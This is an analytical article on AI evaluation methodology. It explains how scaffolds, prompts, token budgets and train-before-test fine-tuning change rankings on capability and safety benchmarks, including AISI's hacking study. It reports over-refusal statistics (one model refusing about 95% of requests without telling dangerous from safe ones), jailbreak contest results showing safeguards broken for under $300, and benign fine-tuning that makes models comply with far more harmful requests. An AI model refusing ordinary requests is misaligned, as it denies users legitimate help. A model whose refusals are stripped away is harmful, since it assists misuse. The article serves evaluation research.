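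Closed developers also differ in how well their safeguards resist attack. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI reports that the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held under the same conditions. Some results do fit the headline about open models. In a public contest of 24 models that Gray Swan ran in November, attacks succeeded most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's open-weight series (11.4% of attempts), and least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%). But these two results are weak evidence about the other 22 models.

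A high refusal rate also does not show that a model recognizes danger. On a small public leaderboard by appliedscientific, the open Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of requests, while Amazon's closed Nova Pro refused almost none. Yet both scored 0.09 on the leaderboard's measure of how well a model tells dangerous requests from safe ones, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Arena plans to test closed models by the same method. If it tests them through their public services, the services' filters will affect the results, and the comparison with the 15 open models will again be between systems with filters and models without them.

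## How much do the scaffold, prompt and token budget matter?

A tester who has switched off a service's filters still has to choose a scaffold, write a prompt and set a token budget. The tester can run every model in the same scaffold, or find the scaffold where each model does best and compare those results. Both approaches seem fair, but they can rank models differently, as Li, Zhou and colleagues found in *Finding the Right Fit* (2026). They ran five models in four scaffolds on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a test of difficult command-line work. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of the models solved.

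| Scaffold | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Claude Opus 5 (closed) | GLM-5.3 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 49.2 | 57.1 | 41.3 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 52.4 | 34.9 | 42.9 | 17.5 |
| PI | 60.3 | 30.2 | 31.7 | 11.1 |
| openJiuwen | 54.0 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 28.6 |
| Best of the four | 60.3 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 28.6 |

Claude leads GPT in OpenHands but trails it in every other scaffold tested. A tester who used only DeepSeek Harness would report that the open GLM-5.3 beats Claude by 8 points, but when each model runs in its best scaffold, Claude leads by 14 points.

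Each score comes from a single pass through 63 tasks, so chance plays a large part. A rough 95% interval for Claude's lead over GPT in OpenHands runs from −9 to +25 points, so Claude may not be better there. GPT's lead in PI is much more certain, with an interval of 14 to 47 points. The gap between the two models changed by 38 points between OpenHands and PI, with an interval of 14 to 62, so the scaffold almost certainly affects the comparison. For GLM-5.3 and Claude, the gap changed by 24 points between OpenHands and DeepSeek Harness, and the interval just includes zero.

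The run records show why some points were lost. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. This ended 55 runs across the study's three benchmarks, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. On one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had worked out a complete design but before it had written any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen. PI sets no time limit on commands, so 34 runs hung on a command that never finished. GPT usually set its own limits and did well there. These failures don't reflect differences in knowledge of the task, and they could also lower a model's score on a hacking test, where agents also work through a command line.

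### Whom each rule favors

Testing all models in the same scaffold favors those whose post-training suits its tools. Li and colleagues cite an experiment that trained one model by reinforcement learning inside different scaffolds. Its score rose by only 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the scaffold its developer had built for it, but by 22.6 points in OpenAI's Codex. The model probably already knew how to work in Qwen Code, so a test in Codex before the extra training would have made it look much weaker than it was. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which crossed ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, reports a similar mismatch. Kimi K3 scored 6 or 7 points lower in Anthropic's Claude Code than expected from Kimi's average across scaffolds and Claude Code's average across models.

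A developer's own scaffold is not always the best one for its model. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of three benchmarks, but Codex never did so for GPT. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also found no clear advantage for the developers' scaffolds. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, estimates how long a task an agent can complete, measured in human working time. It compared the two commercial products with its own general scaffolds: ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results, and Triframe, which generates several possible actions and rates them before choosing one. When METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct with Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of them, or about half. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe may be better, but the difference was not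 statistically significant.

METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so METR used those pairings for its main measurements. Unfamiliar scaffolds also cause technical problems. METR's scoring code at first rejected some correct answers from the commercial products because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes offered further help even though there was no user.

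Choosing the best scaffold for each model favors the models tested in the most scaffolds. Suppose that chance gives each score a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of two equally good scaffolds will then score about 3 points above the model's true rate on average, and the best of four about 5 points above it. A model tested in four scaffolds will therefore score about 2 points higher on average than an equal model tested in two. Closed models are often tested in an extra scaffold because their developers sell one for them. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another. *Harness-Bench* uses this method to measure the gain from choosing a scaffold for each model.

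A compromise is to look for a common scaffold in which no model scores far below its best. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which also found that some rankings reversed when the scaffold changed, compared each model's result in a given scaffold with its best result in any scaffold. Results in OpenCode were closest to those best results overall, and the scaffold suited all three models about equally well.

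### Ranking models or ranking systems

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, built a common testing platform because published agent scores were hard to compare. Earlier work had tested four or more of their nine models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks they chose. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. On a benchmark that involves using live websites, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Scaffolds written for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on one benchmark and 11 of 12 on another.

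Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used a later and larger version of these data to ask how far a ranking would survive a change of scaffold. They divide the variation in scores into parts. One part, $\sigma_M^2$, is how much models differ on average over many tasks and scaffolds. Others measure how much a model's relative standing depends on the task ($\sigma_{MT}^2$) or on the scaffold ($\sigma_{MS}^2$), and $\sigma_e^2$ is what remains. With $n_T$ tasks and $n_S$ scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

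$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T\,n_S}}$$

where 1 is perfect. Adding tasks shrinks two of the terms but leaves $\sigma_{MS}^2/n_S$ as it was. If $\sigma_M^2$ and $\sigma_{MS}^2$ are equal, a test with one scaffold can never exceed a reliability of 0.5, however many tasks it includes. With four scaffolds, the limit rises to 0.8.

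On the nine benchmarks, the reliability of rankings was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems (a model in a given scaffold) and 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. Adding unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds agree on the order of the same models, again on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.15 on the website test and 0.85 on a test of reproducing scientific results. The 95% intervals are wide (0.00 to 0.58 and 0.63 to 0.95) because most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds.

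Scaffolds can also change scores on tests of safe behavior. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models from February 2026 on the same safety questions, both directly and through three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds changed the average score by less than a percentage point. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

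The effect on one comparison was much larger than the average. On questions that test whether a model just agrees with the user, the splitting scaffold lowered the score of the closed Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of the open-weight Llama 4 by 18.8. All six models scored between 11% and 49% when asked directly, so this 35.6-point change in the gap was enough to reverse almost any lead Opus could have had. The scores changed partly because the scaffold usually dropped the multiple-choice options before passing the question on. In a separate experiment, removing the options from otherwise identical questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on several benchmarks. The two formats also had different graders, so these changes may be a poor guide to how the models would behave in use.

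*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a reversal on the more practical task of following a bank's rules of conduct. One Qwen model ranked first of four when a reviewer checked its work (93.6% of cases correct) and last when it had to search for the policy itself (82.1%). Each percentage is based on 156 cases, and the uncertainty intervals of models ranked next to each other overlap. The evidence that scaffolds affect the four models differently is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

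### The UK study of the open-closed gap

AISI used something close to the same-scaffold rule in its July 2026 study of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking. It estimated the lag by finding a closed model with results similar to the open model's and counting the months between their release dates. Because the estimate depends on which closed models exist, it can change only in steps.

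In the first of the study's two parts, models attempted 70 narrow tasks, such as analyzing a compiled program or breaking weak encryption. Each model had five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A technically trained beginner could usually solve the 18 easiest tasks, while the 8 hardest call for an expert with ten or more years' experience. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

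The other part was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI later gave to Kimi K3. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and below the frontier. AISI considers the longer lag weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

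GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. AISI can't tell from the runs alone whether weak hacking skill or weak planning caused the stall. The difference matters for risk because a better scaffold, or a person who takes over the planning, could help a model that plans poorly, but neither would help much if the model lacks the technique.

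Irregular's tests of GLM-5.2 suggest that the problem is planning. The model solved difficult self-contained tasks but none of the multistage scenarios, where it often completed the early stages and then failed to build on them. Irregular concluded that the main gap was in sustained execution rather than the sophistication of the model's techniques. This is consistent with AISI's finding of a shorter lag on narrow tasks, but it doesn't establish what caused the stall at step 11 of a different test. A tester could check by starting the model at step 12 with everything it would have gained by then. If it progressed quickly, step 11 itself was the obstacle. If it soon stalled again on steps it could do in isolation, the cause was probably the length of the attack.

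AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models' maximum capability because it made no special effort to draw that capability out. A better setup might also help the closed models, so the effect on the lag is less certain. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that AISI deliberately holds scores down with a 2.5-million-token cap and a simple scaffold, because without the cap the strongest models succeed too often to measure. It also says that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets. A low cap can therefore make the strongest closed models look closer to the rest than they are. This seems not to have affected the July study, because GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the same closed models as before when AISI repeated the test with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task.

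### What counts as an equal budget

The same token budget can cost far more with one model than with another. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could buy roughly 185 million tokens from GLM-5.2 or 7 billion from DeepSeek V4-Pro. If AISI had given each model the same dollar budget, the open models would have had more attempts or longer ones, although more tokens may not help a model that has stalled.

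Tokens also differ in kind. An agent usually rereads the whole record of its work before each new action, so a long run can consume millions of tokens of input that the model has already seen. CAISI allows for this with weighted tokens:

$$W = 1.00 \times \text{output} + 0.23 \times \text{unique input} + 0.02 \times \text{total input}$$

Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 1 million different tokens, but rereads them so often that its total input is 10 million. The three terms are 200,000, 230,000 and 200,000, so the run uses 630,000 weighted tokens. That is under CAISI's limit of 1 million for its CTF-Archive hacking puzzles, but over its limit of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing software. An unweighted cap of 2.5 million tokens, including rereads, would have stopped the run long before the end.

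Weighted token budgets and message limits each favor some working styles over others. Under the weighted budget, an agent that thinks at length before each action mostly uses its budget on output, which counts in full, while one that takes many short actions mostly rereads earlier text, which counts at only 2%. On ExploitBench, CAISI instead limited each model to 300 messages, which penalizes an agent that takes many short steps but not one that thinks at length.

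### A prompt worth 5 to 10 percent

For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer. The prompt only asks for an explanation, a short exact answer and a confidence score, yet results were 5% to 10% lower without it. On a set of 58 competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8%, behind GPT-5.5 but ahead of Opus 4.8 (95.7%) and Mythos Preview (95.0%). A 5% drop would put GLM-5.2 last of the five models, at about 93%, if the others' scores stayed the same. Its leads over Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are within the margin of error, but the example shows that instructions about answer format can easily change the order of models with close scores.

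CAISI ran most of its agent tests in one simple ReAct scaffold. It notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. Comparing one model's CAISI score with another model's score from elsewhere would therefore tend to disadvantage the model CAISI tested.

### Can small open models match Mythos Preview?

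When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, its examples of the model's skill included finding a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and an attack on another system, FreeBSD. Within days, Stanislav Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could do much of the same analysis. Fort is chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding flaws.

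Fort gave eight models only the function that contained each flaw and asked whether it was secure. All eight, including an open model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, found the FreeBSD flaw, which is a missing length check. The OpenBSD flaw involves a subtler arithmetic error. Only the open GPT-OSS-120B explained it fully. Kimi K2 explained part of it, and Qwen3 32B called the code robust.

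Choosing the function for the models had already made their task much easier. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five larger models, both open and closed, either the whole file or the single function, eight times each. Given the whole FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 never named the right function as its main finding, and GPT-5.4 did so twice. Given only the function, both described the flaw every time. A penetration tester's review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, adds that Fort's OpenBSD prompt told the models to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap around, which is close to the answer.

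A high detection rate also means little if a model reports flaws in safe code. After a reader's challenge, Fort tested six models three times each on the repaired FreeBSD function. Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-20B reported a flaw every time, and only GPT-OSS-120B never did. The other five models' success on the faulty version may partly reflect a tendency to report a flaw whether or not there is one.

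Fort answered the objection about isolated code in *System Over Model*, which describes a simple scanner that gives a model every file in turn and then has it recheck its findings. In this scaffold, GPT-OSS-20B found the FreeBSD flaw in two of three runs and no longer reported it in the repaired code. A scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel with a small closed model, GPT-5.4-nano, produced hundreds of candidate bugs. Fort reviewed the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants and found several real bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one of them. But Fort concedes that the scanner would probably miss most of the flaws AISLE had earlier found in the encryption library OpenSSL, and does not report that it found the OpenBSD flaw.

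In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos, using the same tools and prompt. They told each model which file to search and gave it three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. Kimi K2 had found the FreeBSD flaw in Fort's test, so whether it appears capable depends on whether the tester or the model narrows the search. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7 but lists the identifier of Opus 4, from May 2025, so it is unclear which model was tested.

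These tests don't show that small open models match Mythos. A test that every model passes can't show which is stronger, and recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large codebase or building a working attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos is about seven months ahead of the trend in building attacks (90% interval 3 to 13 months). Epoch AI considers the practical gain in finding flaws unclear because companies with access to Mythos also spent far more on searching, though the model seems to raise fewer false alarms.

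Semgrep's later comparison, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026), appears to put Mythos behind open models, but Semgrep acknowledges that it can't separate the model from the product around it. The task was to find 144 known flaws of a single type, which lets users reach other people's data. Mythos found 20 and Kimi K3 about 35. Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many types of flaw at once, while Kimi K3 ran with a plain prompt. Semgrep also used a different method to match Mythos's findings to the known flaws, and it sells a competing scaffold. When Semgrep ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three scaffolds, the share of flaws the model found varied by a factor of 6.5, and in one scaffold it did worse than Mythos.

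## What changes when every model gets the same training before the test?

Two models can be unequally prepared for a test even when they have the same scaffold, prompt and token budget. If one developer trained its model on thousands of multiple-choice questions and another used none, the first model will probably do better on a multiple-choice test, even if it has no more knowledge of the subject than the second.

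Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task, meaning any use of knowledge about a test during training. A developer might add question-and-answer examples to the pretraining data, or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark scores, much as a student practices on old exam papers. Leaked test answers are a different problem, in which the test's own questions get into the training data and the model can recall them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it still distorts comparisons.

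"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it. The paper compares this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude were better prepared. Afterwards, the organizers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it.

### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They split the models by release date at November 2023, because reports on models released from about then begin to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining.

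To compare models at equal computing power, the analysis estimates each model's pretraining compute as six times its parameters times the tokens it was trained on. By this estimate, Llama 3 8B and the much larger Llama 2 70B used similar amounts, since the smaller model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the larger one on 2 trillion. The regression is

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

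where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy stays at $r$ until log compute reaches $c_e$ and then rises with slope $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute, and $\varepsilon$ is noise.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models and fitted the regression again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. As a check, they trained copies of older models on the same data to imitate newer ones, then trained both the originals and the copies again.

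| Size of the estimated advantage, $\theta$ | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, tested directly | 0.073 | 0.191 |
| Newer over older models, after identical fine-tuning | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Older models with task training over the same models without it | 0.086 | 0.223 |
| The same two groups, after identical fine-tuning | 0.006 | 0.006 |

At equal compute, the newer models led by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After the fine-tuning, neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Most of the change came from the older models, some of which had scored no better than guessing and then gained more than 10 points. In a 2024 preprint by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, which covered 53 models, the leads before fine-tuning were 6.8 and 16.8 points, so some accounts of the work give those figures.

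Leaked answers can't easily explain the pattern. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability, without listing the options. Newer models had almost no advantage in that format (0.001 and 0.012). When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions with the options listed as A to D, the advantage rose to 0.120 and 0.114. A model that had memorized the answers should have benefited in both formats. The newer models' advantage apparently came from being better at answering multiple-choice questions rather than from knowing more.

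The adjustment also changed individual models' rankings on MMLU, by 4.8 places on average and by as many as 16. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than the Llama 2 and Pythia models, and no Pythia model did better than chance. Afterwards, the three families had similar accuracy for their compute.

### How much training is enough?

The method assumes that the extra training continues until more of it would make no difference. Suppose model A scores 50 as released but would score 70 with enough training, and model B scores 60 but would score 65. If the training closes the whole gap for both, A leads 70 to 65. If it closes only half of each gap, A reaches 60 and B reaches 62.5, so B still looks better.

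The training also has to match the test's format. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fine-tuning reduced the newer models' advantage only from 0.036 to 0.024. The test's questions have ten options, while most of the training questions had four, so the models had little practice choosing answers beyond D. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut the questions to four options, the advantage after fine-tuning was 0.016 and no longer statistically significant.

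### Train-before-test, step by step

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned the adjustment into a general procedure and compared it with direct evaluation, which tests each model as released. For each benchmark, the procedure is:

1. Take up to 50,000 examples from the benchmark's training set, and keep up to 1,000 separate examples for validation.
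2. Fine-tune each model on the training examples for five epochs, or passes through the data. Do this at three learning rates, which set how much each step changes the model. For chat models, try the data both with and without the model's chat format.
3. Score saved versions of the model on the validation examples and keep the best. If fine-tuning didn't help, use the original model's result.
4. Run the chosen version on up to 10,000 test questions that played no part in the earlier steps, and rank the models by score.

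The fine-tuning uses LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned 61 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks of language understanding, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models.

To see whether benchmarks agree about which models are better, they used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair of models is concordant if both rankings put the same one ahead and discordant otherwise. For $n$ models without ties,

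$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. The two rankings order two of the six pairs differently (A and B, C and D) and the other four the same way, so Kendall's tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. If training before the test changes the second ranking to A, B, D, C, only C and D are still ordered differently, and tau rises to (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

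Across the 276 pairs of benchmarks, average tau rose from 0.52 under direct evaluation to 0.76 under train-before-test, and agreement increased for 274 of the pairs. On average, two benchmarks ranked roughly 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before training and 12% after it. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, which takes much less compute than training, raised tau only to 0.61. In a 2025 preprint by Zhang and colleagues, which used fixed tuning settings, tau rose from 0.51 to 0.74.

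The choice of benchmarks probably helped a little. Zhang and colleagues left out five on which more than a fifth of the models didn't improve with fine-tuning, so the remaining 24 are ones where the method works.

### Perplexity and a single factor

Higher agreement would mean little if fine-tuning had just imposed a new ranking on the models. Zhang and colleagues checked this with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, the task models are trained on in pretraining. They used encyclopedia articles, questions from online forums and abstracts of scientific papers, all from 2025 and so too recent for any of the models to have seen in training.

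Perplexity and benchmark rankings agreed only moderately under direct evaluation (average tau 0.48) but more closely after fine-tuning (0.74). Among base models, perplexity before fine-tuning also predicted the benchmark ranking after it (0.78), so that ranking seems to reflect something the models had already acquired in pretraining. This prediction was much weaker among chat models (0.51), because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

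Zhang and colleagues also ran the principal component analysis described earlier for *Safetywashing*. The first component accounted for 70% of the variance in scores under direct evaluation and 86% after fine-tuning. Among Qwen models alone, that share rose from 74% to 93%. The component also tracked pretraining compute. In the ranking by this component, a model's base and chat versions were usually adjacent or nearly so. On these benchmarks, much of what post-training added appears to have been preparation that any model could get from a little fine-tuning.

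Like the correlations in *Safetywashing*, this agreement depends partly on the wide range of model sizes. It is much lower among models of similar size, with or without the training.

| Parameters | Average tau, direct evaluation | Average tau, train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
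| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

A tau of 0.28 means that two benchmarks still rank 36% of model pairs in opposite orders. Safety rankings usually compare leading models of similar strength, and for those models identical training would probably resolve fewer disagreements between benchmarks than the headline figure suggests.

### Adapting models without a training set

Many tests have no training set, and the choice of a substitute can affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset.

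Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it examples to copy. It has two stages:

- **One labeled example.** The model attempts a single question many times, and training rewards the attempts that reach the known answer. This mainly teaches the format of the task.
- **Majority vote.** The model then works on the test's own questions without their answers. It writes 32 responses to each question, and training rewards those that give the most common answer.

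If 14 of the 32 responses give the answer 12 and the rest are scattered, those 14 get the reward even when the correct answer is 15. The second stage can therefore make a model more consistent but can't give it the correct answers. Training on the test questions might still give an unfair advantage on those questions. To check, Wang and Heckel adapted models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half, and accuracy was nearly the same on both.

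When every model got the same training before the test, the correlation between model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Wang and Heckel also compared a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that various groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 percentage points before this training and by almost nothing after it. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, kept a lead, so some post-training adds ability that brief training before a test can't supply. The scores from before the training come from the models' original papers, so different test conditions may explain part of the narrowing.

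A test of medical diagnosis gave a similar result. The model is given a patient's history, examination, laboratory results and scans, and has to pick which of four conditions the patient has. With one labeled case per condition, Gemma-3-1B improved from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%, and MedGemma-3-4B improved from 69.4% to 86%. Two small Qwen3 models reached about the level of human doctors.

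The labeled example matters most when the task is unfamiliar. Without it, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with the majority. In a trial with a small Qwen3 model on GSM8K, the whole method took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, while supervised fine-tuning took 32 times as long.

### Would it work for dangerous capabilities?

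No study appears to have applied train-before-test to a safety benchmark, whether it measures dangerous capability or refusals. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues mention safety only once, when they say that predictions about fine-tuned specialist models might be more useful for safety purposes than predictions about general models.

Giving every model the same training before capability tests is worth trying. If a model can do worse than chance at diagnosis because the task is unfamiliar, it could also get a reassuringly low score on a test of hazardous biology. Small models are especially likely to be underestimated. In the MMLU experiment, older models began to beat chance at about the compute of Pythia 6.9B. After training on 64,000 examples, they began to beat it at about the compute of Pythia 410M, which has a seventeenth as many parameters. Equal training would also compare the potential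 of the base models more closely than direct evaluation does, though fine-tuned models would keep any lasting skills from their post-training.

Finding suitable training data is harder for dangerous tasks than for school mathematics. Zhang and colleagues required at least 1,000 training examples per benchmark, while ExploitBench has only 41 tasks. A large set of worked exploits would also teach new hacking skills. Harmless substitutes might be enough for tests with a simple format. Training on the MMLU practice questions also removed the newer models' advantage on ARC and HellaSwag, so ordinary biology questions might prepare models for a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. It is much less clear what harmless practice would prepare an agent for a 32-step network attack.

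The reinforcement-learning method doesn't need a training set, but it doesn't yet cover the hacking tests described earlier. Wang and Heckel say that majority voting is a poor guide for code, because agreement among programs doesn't show that any of them is correct. They also have not tried the method on tasks that take several rounds of interaction.

Refusals would complicate the voting too. Suppose a model refuses a hazardous question in 20 of 32 responses. If the program counts a refusal as an answer, refusal wins the vote and training reinforces it. If the program ignores refusals, training rewards only responses that answer the question, and the model learns to stop refusing. Either way, training changes the model's willingness to answer as well as its familiarity with the task.

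### Identical training can reverse a safety ranking

The problem is worse in a safeguard test, which measures refusal itself. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, gave eight open-weight chat models the same brief LoRA fine-tuning on harmless data. Each run used 1,600 examples from one of five datasets, and the researchers repeated it three times per dataset. Three datasets contain general instructions and answers, one contains mathematics problems (GSM8K), and one contains medical exam questions. The table shows the share of 288 harmful requests that each of three models carried out.

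| Model | As released | After instruction data (9 runs) | After mathematics or medical data (6 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0% to 59.0% | 0.3% to 1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3% to 33.7% | 1.4% to 3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2% to 91.7% | 21.9% to 28.1% |

As released, Llama complied with 2 harmful requests and Qwen with 9. After training on the instruction data, Llama complied with more harmful requests in every run than Qwen did in any run. The same training therefore reversed their ranking, although the original gap was small. After training on the mathematics and medical data, the models stayed close to their original compliance levels. A tester who trained every model before a refusal test could therefore get a different safety ranking depending on which harmless data they picked.

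The fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each released model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the classifier still separated them almost perfectly, even in models that now complied with most harmful requests. The separation shrank only at the last point before the answer began, and most in the models whose refusals had weakened most. A safeguard score taken after identical training would therefore mostly reflect how well each model's tendency to refuse withstood that training. Such a score is useful for a model that customers will fine-tune, but it doesn't describe the model as released.

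Choosing task data instead of instruction data would not reliably avoid the problem. In Cao and colleagues' tests, training on GSM8K raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to preserve refusals during fine-tuning, reports that ordinary training on GSM8K substantially reduced safety in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that barely changed in the table above. The two studies used different procedures, so each result could be right for its own settings. Train-before-test also uses up to 250,000 training examples, counting repeats, which is far more than Cao and colleagues used.

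More training doesn't always lead to more harmful answers, however. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small chat models for five epochs on several tasks. The share of answers judged harmful generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. For two of the models, both with 8 billion parameters, it ended close to where it began. Choosing the saved version with the best task accuracy therefore also affects the safety result, because it determines how much training the tested model has had.

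Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that the automatic judge can count a loss of capability as a loss of safety. Two of their training tasks, ARC and BoolQ, are among the 24 benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used, and their correct answers are single letters or words. Some models trained on them began to answer safety questions in the same way. The judge marked many of these replies as unsafe, even though answering "B" to a request for help with a crime provides no help.

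The closest existing design is in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), which measured safety in the base model, after standard post-training that included refusals, and again after harmless training on mathematics. It therefore reported the effect of the mathematics training separately instead of combining everything into a single score. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) also tested models before and after training on GSM8K and found that safety declined by very different amounts across models, even though all of them had rarely complied with harmful requests beforehand.

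### Equal treatment of unequal models

The same training can help one model and damage another. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the learning rate they first used for smaller models lowered accuracy in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and several others, so they trained those models at a tenth of that rate. With identical settings, some of the newer models would have looked worse than they were. Zhang and colleagues tried the same three learning rates on every model and used the best one for each. Both studies therefore gave every model the same data and roughly the same effort, but not identical settings.

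Results also vary by chance. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, three runs with the same model and data differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. One run per model is therefore too few to rank models whose scores are close.

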